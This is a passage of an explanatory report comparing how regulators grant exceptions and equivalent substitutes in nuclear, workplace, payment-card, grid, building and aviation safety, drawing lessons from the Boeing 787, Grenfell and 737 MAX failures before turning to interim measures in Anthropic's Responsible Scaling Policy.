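Burning wood forms a layer of char that insulates the wood beneath it, so engineers can make a column thicker than its load requires and let the outer layer burn. Their accepted method for calculating the extra thickness covered only fires of up to two hours. The US Forest Products Laboratory burned sample columns for longer. *Ascent MKE* (Korb, 2020), by the tower's architect, gives a prescribed charring rate of 1.5 inches an hour and a measured rate of about 1.3. Three hours at the measured rate would burn away about 3.9 inches, and Ascent's exposed columns have a sacrificial layer four inches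 thick.

The tests measured how fast the wood burned in sample columns that carried no load, so the engineers then had to calculate whether the remaining core would hold up the building. The USDA Forest Service describes the tests as proof that oversized columns "do not lose structural integrity", but tests without a load can't prove that. The laboratory tested the Austrian spruce that the builders used and two other species, and Thornton Tomasetti reports similar results for all three.

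The city's top building official, Preston Cole, was a forester by profession and enthusiastic about the project. In July 2018 he told the committee that handled variances to get the tower "across the finish line" without compromising public safety. An adjudicator who wants a project to succeed is a weak check on it. But the committee invited two senior fire officials to advise it, and one committee member told ENR that it would have refused the petition without their support. The acting fire chief said they had doubts at first about "the seeming lunacy of building a high-rise out of wood", and the test results helped overcome those doubts.

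Cole's successor granted the variance in July 2020, two years after the team first presented the idea to the committee. The conditions included concrete stairwells, two separate water supplies for the sprinklers and extra smoke detection in each apartment. The tower also had to have a working water pipe for firefighters from the time the first timber went in. Thornton Tomasetti inspected the structure during construction, which Fernandez and colleagues present as an additional check. The inspections did check the builders' work, but the firm was in a poor position to find mistakes in its own design.

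### How exceptions can lead to a rule

Ascent relied on an earlier exception. In 2017 Portland, Oregon, gave a permit to Framework, a 12-storey timber building, under the IBC's alternatives clause. Its designers had to show that it would perform as well as a concrete building of the same height. With federal grants, they tested a loaded beam-to-column connection in a two-hour fire. Framework was never built, for lack of money, but Ascent used the same connection wherever the joints were exposed, and Framework's fire engineer advised the Ascent team.

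The 2021 IBC then allowed timber buildings of up to 18 storeys. Ascent was approved too late to be evidence for that change. *Tall mass timber code changes receive final approval* (Fabris, 2019) reported that the ICC had already approved all 14 necessary proposals. An ICC committee had begun studying tall timber buildings in 2015 and commissioned its own fire tests. According to Koch and colleagues, who work for a timber trade association, five tests took place in 2017 in furnished apartments inside a two-storey timber structure. In the three tests without sprinklers, the committee wanted the fire to burn out the contents of the rooms and then cool below 300°C within four hours, so that exposed timber would not reignite.

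Critics objected that a two-storey structure could not represent an 18-storey building. According to ICC (2018), the committee replied that a fire confined to one apartment behaves the same way on any floor. This is reasonable for the fire itself, but firefighters still have to get water to it. The committee calculated that a single fire engine could supply hoses up to 461 feet above the ground. It first proposed a height limit of 360 feet and, after objections, settled on 270. The tallest class of timber building needs the same fire ratings as the strongest class of concrete or steel building, which has no general height limit. The committee accepted equal ratings as evidence but kept a margin in the height limit in case they were not enough.

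Exceptions can supply evidence for a rule when applicants have to produce and publish test results to get them. Engineers elsewhere can now use the published charring rates from Ascent, a timber tower. The number of approvals would be much weaker evidence, because a timber tower that has never had a serious fire provides little evidence of how it would perform in one. The record of the flap levers on Boeing's earlier aircraft was more informative because crews used them on every flight.

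The 2024 code loosened the 2021 rules after later tests. The floor panels in the 2017 tests contained glue that could fail in a fire, so the committee had allowed only small areas of exposed timber. Swedish tests in 2020 used panels with heat-resistant glue, and the new code allows fully exposed ceilings in timber buildings of up to 12 storeys. Ascent would still need a variance because it has seven storeys more than the code's maximum, and the code requires buildings in the tallest class to cover all their timber.

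## What happens when a requirement cannot be met at all?

Ascent's designers could test their substitute against the rule. Some applicants have no substitute as good, and building officials usually reject their requests. The Town of Truckee, California, states in *Alternates to the Codes* that financial hardship "is not an adequate reason to violate the building code". The FAA likewise ignores an airline's own savings when considering an exemption. Some nuclear, workplace and information-security rules give more weight to hardship but require something in return.

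### Two tests for a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, makes parts of private engineering codes legally binding, such as rules for how a plant must inspect the welds in its pipes. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, 10 CFR 50.55a(z) lets a plant use an alternative in either of two cases. The plant can show that the alternative would provide "an acceptable level of quality and safety", or that following the code would cause hardship or unusual difficulty "without a compensating increase in the level of quality and safety".

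Suppose the code requires a full examination of a weld that workers can reach only by spending hours in a radioactive room. Under the first test, the plant might propose a probe that finds cracks from outside the room. Under the second, it might propose a simple check for leaks, a weaker method, and argue that the full examination would expose workers to radiation and reveal little more. The plant does not have to show that the two methods are equally good, but the NRC has to estimate how much safety the full examination would add, because a large enough gain would justify the hardship.

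The plant has to prove its case under either test, and the director of the NRC's reactor office must authorise the alternative before the plant uses it. Sometimes a plant learns only during an inspection that it cannot do what the code requires, perhaps because a pipe support blocks the probe. It can then ask for relief up to 12 months after the inspection interval ends, but must base the request on problems it met when it tried to comply. The NRC can grant relief only if it finds that doing so will not endanger life or property. It also considers the burden that compliance would place on the plant, and it may impose other requirements in exchange for the relief.

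For other reactor regulations, a plant may need an exemption under 10 CFR 50.12. eCFR's *Specific exemptions* requires, among other conditions, that the exemption not present "an undue risk to the public health and safety", which is a looser standard than equal safety. The plant also needs one of six special circumstances. Hardship counts only if the costs are well above what the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, or what similar plants pay. A plant can also qualify if it needs only temporary relief and has tried in good faith to comply, or if applying the rule would not serve the rule's purpose.

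### Nine hundred fire-protection exemptions

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and impaired the reactor's cooling systems. *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the prescriptive rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 1980. Each reactor must have at least one set of cables and equipment that can still shut it down safely after a fire. If two sets run through the same area, the plant can keep them more than 20 feet apart with nothing combustible between them, provided the area has detectors and sprinklers. Otherwise it needs a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, or for one hour if the area has detectors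 and sprinklers.

By then, companies had built or nearly finished about half of the country's nuclear plants. The NRC explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About Fire Protection* that it granted exemptions where changing an existing plant would have brought negligible safety gains. By 2001 it had granted more than 900, for a fleet of about a hundred reactors. The NRC (2008) maintained that it had evaluated every exemption to ensure equivalent safety, which is more than the exemption rule required.

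Many of the exemptions let a plant rely on its staff instead of walls and distance. If a fire disabled the cables to a pump, for example, a worker would turn a valve by hand. Officials at one site told GAO they relied on 584 such actions, which the NRC had approved under 15 exemptions. At one site, workers would have to complete more than 20 actions within 25 minutes. Each action may be reasonable by itself, but the same few people may have to carry out many of them during the same fire.

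Plants also used manual actions that the NRC had never formally approved. Some plant officials told GAO that NRC staff had agreed verbally, and others had copied actions the agency had approved in similar situations. NRC officials said inspectors may have accepted these actions because they thought them safe, although the agency's position was that they broke the rules. In 2005 the NRC proposed allowing manual actions generally if plants had automatic fire detection and suppression. The industry objected that the suppression equipment would be expensive and that plants would still need exemptions. The NRC withdrew the proposal a year later and told plants to apply for exemptions or modify their equipment by March 2009.

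When fire-protection equipment was faulty, a plant could take "interim compensatory measures" without asking first. These were mostly fire watches, in which employees patrol or stay in an area to look for signs of fire. One plant used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its fire barriers. The NRC's guidance called for prompt repairs but set no time limit. The agency had no central database of exemptions, manual actions or long-running interim measures, so it could not easily see how much the industry depended on them.

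GAO visited only 10 of the 65 nuclear sites, so its examples do not show how common these problems were. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and the NRC said that none had threatened a safe shutdown. This is only weak evidence that the exemptions were safe, because most of the fires were in areas that do not affect shutdown or happened while the reactor was already off.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) reported that the NRC had created an online guide to its approved exemptions. The NRC had not adopted GAO's recommendation to limit how long plants could rely on interim measures, but it did start tracking those that had lasted more than 18 months. The number of plant areas with such measures rose during the second half of 2011.

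### Changing the standard instead

In 2004 the NRC allowed plants to follow a different fire standard, the National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 805. A plant that adopts it uses fire models and estimates of the likelihood and consequences of accidents to find where a fire would be most dangerous, and can then concentrate its spending there. One plant that had made the change still had a lot of degraded fire wrap, the material that protects cables from heat. The plant added detectors that pick up particles from overheating cables before there is any smoke. An operator told GAO that, according to the plant's analysis, the wrap and the upgrades together gave sufficient protection. Under the older rules, the plant would have had to repair the wrap or justify another exception.

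The new standard therefore reduces the number of exceptions partly by changing what counts as compliance. This is reasonable if the risk estimates are sound. Some operators and experts told GAO that the NRC's guidance overstated the risk because there had been too few fires to produce realistic estimates, but the NRC disagreed.

The NRC considered making the standard compulsory but was not sure that it could show a large enough improvement in safety. It already regarded plants that met the older rules as safe, including those that did so through approved exceptions. It would have had difficulty arguing that these plants now needed something better after approving so many exceptions. The NRC approved the first programme under the new standard in June 2010 and later approved 26 more. It expects no further plants to apply.

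The NRC now wants to rely less on exemptions in general. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports an official's remark that the goal is to avoid regulating by exemption. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would extend the two tests in 50.55a(z) to everything in section 50.55a. The tests date from 1971 and would stay the same. In 2024 the NRC added definitions to the section without letting plants propose alternatives to them, so a plant that wanted to use a different definition needed a full exemption.

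Another part of the proposal would let plants change some methods of safety analysis without asking the NRC each time, if the agency had approved their programme for checking such methods. The NRC would judge the programme, and plants would decide on individual changes. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) notes that reducing or eliminating exemptions is a recurring theme of the proposal. Plants could still make some of the same departures by other routes, so the total number of departures might not fall. The proposal was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change the NRC had completed under the same executive order.

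### Workplace variances

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer that cannot meet a new standard by the date it takes effect can ask the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for a temporary variance. OSHA treats these employers differently from those that prefer another method. The reason must be a shortage of qualified people, materials or equipment, or construction that the employer cannot finish in time; lack of money does not qualify. In the meantime, the employer must take all available steps to protect its workers and have an effective programme for complying as quickly as practicable.

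A temporary variance lasts only as long as the employer needs to comply, up to a year, and OSHA can renew it at most twice. A similar rule would suit the AI developer waiting for its two-person devices, because it would firmly limit the delay.

To get a permanent variance, an employer has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that its workplace will be "as safe and healthful" as it would be under the standard. The employer does not have to show that compliance is impossible, although employers often apply because it is difficult. Builders of tall chimneys have used such variances since the 1970s. OSHA's standard requires a hoist tower for lifting workers, but a narrow chimney leaves little room for one inside, and its taper makes it hard to attach one outside. OSHA has let these companies lift workers in a cage that runs along guide ropes, subject to detailed safety conditions.

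Employers must tell workers about either kind of application and about the workers' right to ask for a hearing, by giving a copy to the workers' representative and posting a summary where staff will see it. OSHA publishes applications and decisions in the Federal Register. These notices bring in people who know how the job is really done and who will get hurt if the substitute fails. A permanent variance has no expiry date, but after six months the employer, the workers or OSHA can seek to change or revoke it.

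An employer that never applied can still argue, after an inspector cites it, that compliance was infeasible. It must prove this and show either that it protected workers in some other way or that no other protection was feasible. By then, its workers have already been exposed to the hazard.

### Payment cards and power grids

Contracts require businesses that handle card payments to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which is written by a council the card companies founded. A shop might have an old till that cannot run the security software the standard requires. If the shop documents a legitimate technical or business constraint, it can use a compensating control, such as isolating the till from the rest of its network and monitoring all the till's traffic.

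The control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence and deal with the additional risk. It must also go beyond what the standard already demands, so the shop cannot count a firewall it needed anyway. The shop records the constraint, the risk and the control on a worksheet, along with how it tested the control and will maintain it. An assessor reviews this at each annual assessment.

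Version 4 of the standard, published in 2022, added a "customized approach" for companies that could meet a requirement as written but would rather do something else. Most requirements now have a stated objective, which the company can meet with its own control. This approach requires more paperwork than a compensating control does, including a description of the control, evidence that it works and a risk analysis that the company reviews at least once a year. The assessor must then devise tests for the control, and may not be someone who helped design it. Companies can't use this approach for some requirements, such as the ban on storing a card's security code after a payment has gone through.

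The company usually chooses and pays its assessor, and the documents stay private. A bank or card company can question the result, but customers do not learn that a substitute measure protects their card details.

Electricity companies have a similar problem with old equipment, because substation devices can stay in service for decades. Their cybersecurity standards come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which works under federal oversight. Where a standard applies only if "technically feasible", a company can seek a technical feasibility exception from its regional enforcement body. It must offer other measures that achieve at least comparable security. The grounds for an exception include technical limits and costs that far exceed the benefit to reliability.

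NERC has gradually replaced these exceptions by writing the limits of old equipment into the standards themselves. An earlier standard required passwords of at least six characters where technically feasible. Its successor requires eight, or as many as the device supports if that is fewer, so the owner of an old device complies without requesting an exception. In 2024 NERC adopted revisions that would end the exception process and use the phrase "per system capability" instead. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proposed approving them in September 2025. This would save a lot of paperwork for devices that nobody can upgrade, but a company would decide for itself what its equipment can do and defend that judgement at a later audit.

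### Why security exceptions need an end date

A security exception can become more dangerous even if nothing changes on site, whereas a narrow staircase that an official approves today will be just as wide in ten years. Somebody may discover a flaw in the old till's software after its manufacturer has stopped issuing repairs, and a control that was adequate last year may no longer stop an attack. Unlike a fire, an attacker who learns of an exception can deliberately target it. Companies therefore have good reason to keep the details private, which leaves fewer outsiders to notice that an exception has lasted too long.

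An end date forces the company to make its case again with current information. Without one, the regulator has to discover for itself that the original case no longer holds. The date also has to have consequences, because a company that can keep operating past it without a new decision has little reason to pay for the repair, as happened at the plant with the five-year fire watch.

| Regime | Test | Burden of proof | Expiry | Publicity | Decision-maker |
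|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC alternative | Acceptable quality and safety, or hardship without a compensating safety gain | Plant | Set in the authorisation; can exceed one inspection interval | Public record, with some details withheld | Director of the NRC's reactor office |
| NRC exemption | No undue risk, plus a special circumstance | Plant | No general limit | Public record, with some details withheld | NRC |
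| OSHA temporary variance | Cannot comply in time; all available protection; programme to comply | Employer | One year at most, renewable twice | Notice to workers; Federal Register | OSHA |
| OSHA permanent variance | As safe and healthful as the standard | Employer, by a preponderance of the evidence | None; open to change after six months | Notice to workers; Federal Register | OSHA |
| PCI DSS compensating control | Documented constraint; similar defence | Company | Annual review | Private | Assessor, subject to the bank or card company |
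| PCI DSS customized approach | Meets the stated objective | Company | Annual review | Private | Assessor, subject to the bank or card company |
| Grid feasibility exception | Compliance infeasible or far too costly; comparable security | Electricity company | End date where compliance is foreseeable | Confidential | Regional enforcement body, under NERC |

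## When have approved substitutes failed, and why?

No serious fire tested the nuclear industry's exemptions in the years GAO examined. In other industries, accidents have tested approvals, and official investigators have explained how the evidence behind them was flawed. Three well-documented cases are the Boeing 787's batteries, the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London and the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

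In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA it planned to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The existing rules did not adequately cover the ways such batteries fail, so the FAA replaced part of the ordinary battery rule with nine special conditions, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). One condition required a design that would prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". This is called thermal runaway, in which a cell becomes so hot that its own chemical reactions heat it further, until it releases smoke and flammable liquid.

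Boeing predicted in its safety assessment that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. It also assumed that if an internal short circuit made a cell vent, the failure would not spread to the other seven cells or start a fire.

GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, based the predicted rate on about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed in service. This was a large sample, since 14,000 cells accumulate about 120 million hours in a single year. The statistical method was normal industry practice, but the assumption that industrial and aircraft use were alike was weak. Industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the stresses on industrial and aircraft cells.

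The belief that one cell's failure would not spread to others rested mainly on one test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. The test used a pre-production battery at 10 to 15°C, about the temperature of the aircraft's equipment bay in flight, but the battery's approved maximum was 70°C. The battery's case was not electrically grounded, though it would be in the aircraft. The companies told investigators that they had done other nail tests on batteries, but no records of these were available.

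On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston after its passengers had left, and one firefighter received minor injuries. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the rate Boeing had predicted, one would expect about 0.005 battery ventings in that time, and the odds against two or more would be tens of thousands to one. Two events are enough to reject Boeing's prediction, though too few to measure the true rate precisely.

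Investigators then repeated the nail test at 70°C, with the case still ungrounded, and the failure spread to every cell. Japanese investigators tested three more batteries. The failure spread in the two with grounded cases, one of them at only 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one. Either heat or grounding seems to have been enough to change the result, and the 2006 test had included neither.

The companies also had warnings. A development battery started a fire at a supplier's building in the same month as the original nail test, and a cell vented during a laboratory test in 2009. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit in both cases. The 2009 failure stayed within one cell, which Boeing later cited in defending its reasoning. The NTSB replied that the test was not designed to show whether a failure would spread.

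The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice. In its assessment, Boeing assumed that a failure would stay in one cell, but it neither stated nor justified that assumption. Boeing engineers acting for the FAA and the FAA's own engineers both reviewed the assessment, and neither group caught the omission. The certification documents did not link each special condition to the tests meant to show compliance with it. If they had, someone would probably have noticed that no certification test put a cell into thermal runaway. The FAA had written a suitable condition, but it accepted weak evidence that Boeing had met it.

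The FAA grounded the American 787 fleet in January 2013 and let it return in April with redesigned batteries. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. This protection works even if engineers misjudge how often cells fail or why. That mattered because Japanese investigators could not establish what caused the short circuit in the second aircraft, as FlightGlobal reported. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes another battery event a year later, when a technician at Narita airport saw white smoke under a parked 787, outside the aircraft, where the new duct was meant to send it.

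The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test such batteries as installed and under the worst conditions, and that applicants identify and justify their main assumptions. It also recommended that the FAA consult independent experts early when certifying new technology.

### Cladding at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire in one flat spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower. It killed 72 people, the most in any UK residential fire since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024). A recent refurbishment had added combustible foam insulation to the tower and covered the insulation with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily.

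The law set a performance requirement that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire. Government guidance described two main ways to meet it in a tall building. A builder could use insulation and other materials that hardly burn, or have a laboratory build a full-scale sample of the wall and light a fire beneath it. But a test covers only one combination of panel, insulation and fixings, and it takes time and money. The industry therefore came to accept desktop assessments too, in which a fire specialist studied tests of similar walls and gave an opinion on whether the proposed wall would have passed. The Building Control Alliance, an industry group, recognised these assessments in guidance in 2014.

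This can be reasonable if the specialist knows how each difference between the walls affects a fire. That is often hard to know with cladding, because a wider gap behind a panel or a different way of attaching it can change how quickly flames climb.

Grenfell Tower's walls do not seem to have had even a desktop assessment. Private product certificates played a larger part. By the time of the refurbishment, they had become "a powerful marketing tool", according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's 2024 *Phase 2 Report*. The British Board of Agrément, a certification body, had certified the panels and one brand of insulation, Kingspan K15. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors, had certified K15 and Celotex RS5000, the main insulation on the tower.

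Builders could rivet the panels flat to a wall or, as at Grenfell, fold them into shallow trays called cassettes. Arconic, the manufacturer, had tested both forms and knew that the cassettes burned far more fiercely. The British Board of Agrément's certificate covered both, but its fire classification came from a test of riveted panels. Kingspan kept citing a 2005 test of its K15 foam after changing how it made the foam. Celotex passed a full-scale test with the help of fire-resisting boards that it left out of its marketing.

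According to CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen*, the Inquiry concluded that the manufacturers had used deliberate and sustained strategies to mislead the market, and that both certification bodies had failed to ensure that their certificates were accurate and based on test evidence. The Inquiry also criticised the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that ran many of the full-scale tests, for "unprofessional conduct" and "a lack of scientific rigour". Weaknesses in its testing had left it exposed to unscrupulous manufacturers.

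Privatisation in 1997 cannot be the whole explanation for BRE's failings, because the Grenfell Inquiry traced its poor work on external walls back to 1991, when the government still owned it. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* presents BRE as a respected laboratory that commerce corrupted after privatisation, and dependence on manufacturers' fees probably did make matters worse.

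In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats and some other buildings more than 18 metres tall. It kept desktop assessments elsewhere but restricted them. Under its current guidance, an assessment should not be a way to avoid a necessary test, and specialists should make one only if they have enough relevant test evidence.

The Inquiry wanted a single construction regulator that would also certify products. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) accepts the single regulator but leaves testing and certification to separate bodies, under stronger oversight, because doing both would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator. That concern is reasonable, since a regulator would be reluctant to admit that its own certificate was wrong. But manufacturers will still choose and pay the certifiers, so much depends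 on how strong the oversight is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes resulted from a failure of delegated judgement, not a faulty equivalence finding. They are still relevant to substitutes because somebody has to judge each one, and the FAA sometimes delegates that task to the applicant's employees.

American law allows the FAA to delegate much of the examination and testing behind a certificate. In 2005 the FAA created a programme for delegating this work to whole organisations, and Boeing joined in August 2009. Engineers employed by Boeing, known as authorised representatives, check designs and test reports on the FAA's behalf, but only the FAA can issue the type certificate. The arrangement spares the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers and uses people who know the aircraft well, but those people may have to tell their own employer that its new design is not acceptable.

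The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. Boeing assumed pilots would quickly correct any malfunction, although most of them did not know MCAS existed.

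On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air MAX down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's authorised representatives agreed in 2013 with a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and additional pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation. Both problems were central to the two crashes, but nobody passed the concerns to the FAA.

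Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on the assumption that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and was not required to. The committee thought that commercial pressure contributed, because Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus and wanted to keep down costs and pilot training. It also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

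Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and its language is harsh. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2021, finding that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's delegation structure did not ensure that the engineers acting for the FAA were independent enough. The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Stricter enforcement would therefore not have been enough, because the process allowed the FAA to approve a system it did not fully understand.

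Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and it may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how crews will react. The act also allows larger penalties for unduly pressuring these employees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

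Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule on how much of a changed aircraft must meet current standards. That rule was important in certifying the MAX because the aircraft was a new version of a design the FAA first certified in 1967.

### What Boeing may approve today

Each aircraft that leaves the factory needs its own airworthiness certificate, separate from the approval of its design. Boeing used to issue these certificates for the FAA. The agency stopped this for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some certificates again, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025).

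Over eight months, the FAA found that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or FAA inspectors had issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it therefore returned the job of issuing them to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). The agency had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment because both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories at about the same time. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and its staff may be less careful when nobody is comparing them. The FAA plans to continue its inspections and audits, but DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) had concluded that the agency's processes for finding and resolving production problems were not effective.

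The experiment also provides little evidence about design decisions, since MCAS would have been just as dangerous in a perfectly built aircraft. The FAA (2026) states that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the MAX 7's flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts. The agency has therefore returned a routine inspection task to Boeing while taking a larger part in the kind of design judgement that failed on the original MAX.

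### How the causes compare

In both Boeing cases, the company relied on an important assumption it had not tested. It assumed in one that a failure would stay in a single battery cell, and in the other that pilots would react in time. Most assumptions in safety arguments turn out to be harmless, but these were dangerous because an error would put people at serious risk and Boeing had not designed the aircraft to cope with one. The FAA's draft guidance, which Boeing said it had used for the 787, recommended extra caution in the analysis or the design when data could not justify a critical assumption. Boeing later added that caution to the 787's design with the steel box.

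The evidence for the battery and the cladding also came from products or conditions that differed from those in actual use. Boeing applied results from industrial cells, and from a cool, ungrounded battery, to an aircraft in service. The British Board of Agrément applied a result for riveted panels to cassettes. The Ascent tower's engineers had a similar gap in their evidence, but they knew about it and used calculations to cover it. An AI developer would have the same kind of gap if it tested its guard's bag searches on a quiet morning and relied on them during a busy shift change.

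The third cause was that the judge depended on the applicant. Boeing employed the engineers who reviewed the MAX for the FAA, and manufacturers paid the bodies that certified their cladding. But independence would not have been enough to prevent the battery fires. The FAA's own engineers also missed the assumption, partly because the technology was new to them. They needed outside expertise, so the NTSB recommended a panel.

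More testing might have prevented the battery fires, but it would have done less at Grenfell or on the MAX, because the companies already had unfavourable test results. Arconic knew how the cassettes burned, and Boeing knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator. A duty to disclose such results would have helped more in those cases than another test whose results the companies could also withhold.

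Investigators work backwards from an accident, which makes the faulty assumption easier to see than it was beforehand. Other aircraft and buildings may rely on assumptions that are just as poorly supported but happen to be true.

### How often do departures cause accidents?

Most departures from a rule probably cause no accident. The FAA set special conditions for the 787 on 13 subjects besides its batteries, and made several equivalence findings. The NTSB did not link the Boston fire to any of these, although it was investigating only that fire, not the whole aircraft. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the inspector general acknowledged the FAA's "admirable safety record" while listing its failures on the MAX.

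Full compliance with the ordinary rules does not guarantee safety either. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. A fair test of substitutes would therefore compare their accident rate with the rate under the ordinary rules.

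No overall figures of this kind appear to exist for aviation or building. To produce them, somebody would have to count the departures, record how long each was in use, decide which accidents it had caused, and do the same for comparable designs that followed the rules. The FAA's public database lists its equivalence findings but not what happened afterwards.

A record without accidents would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,000 similar and independent departures had caused no accident, the true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That might be acceptable for a narrow staircase but not for an airliner's flight controls. Departures are often not independent, because many applicants rely on the same product or the same argument. After the Grenfell fire, officials found similar panels on more than 400 other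 tall buildings in England. Before the fire, each of those buildings would have counted as evidence that the panels were safe.

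## What substitutes do AI developers' frameworks allow?

Departures from AI developers' own rules are easier to identify and count when the rules are specific. A cluster without a two-person device on every machine is an exception if the framework requires those devices, but it may comply if the framework requires only adequate security. The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly set general standards of the second kind, although some clauses are firmer.

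### Interim measures in Anthropic's second policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, came closest to the equivalence tests of aviation and building. It linked capability thresholds to sets of protective measures called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required the two ASL-3 standards. One covered persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the other covered theft of its weights.

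If Anthropic could not put these protections in place at once, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures. These measures had to "provide the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 Standard" and be faster or simpler to implement. The two officers had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

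The clause therefore covered interim measures only if they were also equivalent substitutes. This is stricter than OSHA's temporary variance, which requires an employer to provide all available protection but not equal protection. Assurance normally means grounds for believing that a measure works, so a promising but untested measure would probably not have qualified.

Anthropic gives examples of substitutes that might be equally good and quick to adopt. The company could block some of the model's answers, make its automated monitoring more sensitive, or pass questions on a dangerous subject to a less capable model. A model that lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon may be at least as safe as a more capable one behind a good filter, though biologists would get worse answers. For security, Anthropic could keep the weights in an isolated network, used for nothing else, that fully met the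 ASL-3 standard while the rest of the company caught up. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that customers noticed least.

If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic promised to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, to delete the weights. It expected to do this rarely. The clause set no time limit on interim measures, but Anthropic could not train an equally or more capable model until it met the security standard, which gave it a strong reason to meet that standard. The deployment standard had no such restriction, so a temporary filter could have stayed in place for years without delaying training.

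The developer whose two-person devices were late could have used this clause if its slow connection, cages and bag searches gave the same assurance. An equivalent measure only has to cover the threats that the original standard covers, and the ASL-3 security standard excluded theft by employees who already had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. If the devices were part of the developer's ASL-3 protections, a substitute would not have had to stop those employees.

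A separate clause allowed a lasting substitution. Anthropic could give trusted users, such as vetted researchers, a version of the model with fewer safeguards if it showed that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic suggested combining background checks, access controls, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans.

### From required controls to a strong argument

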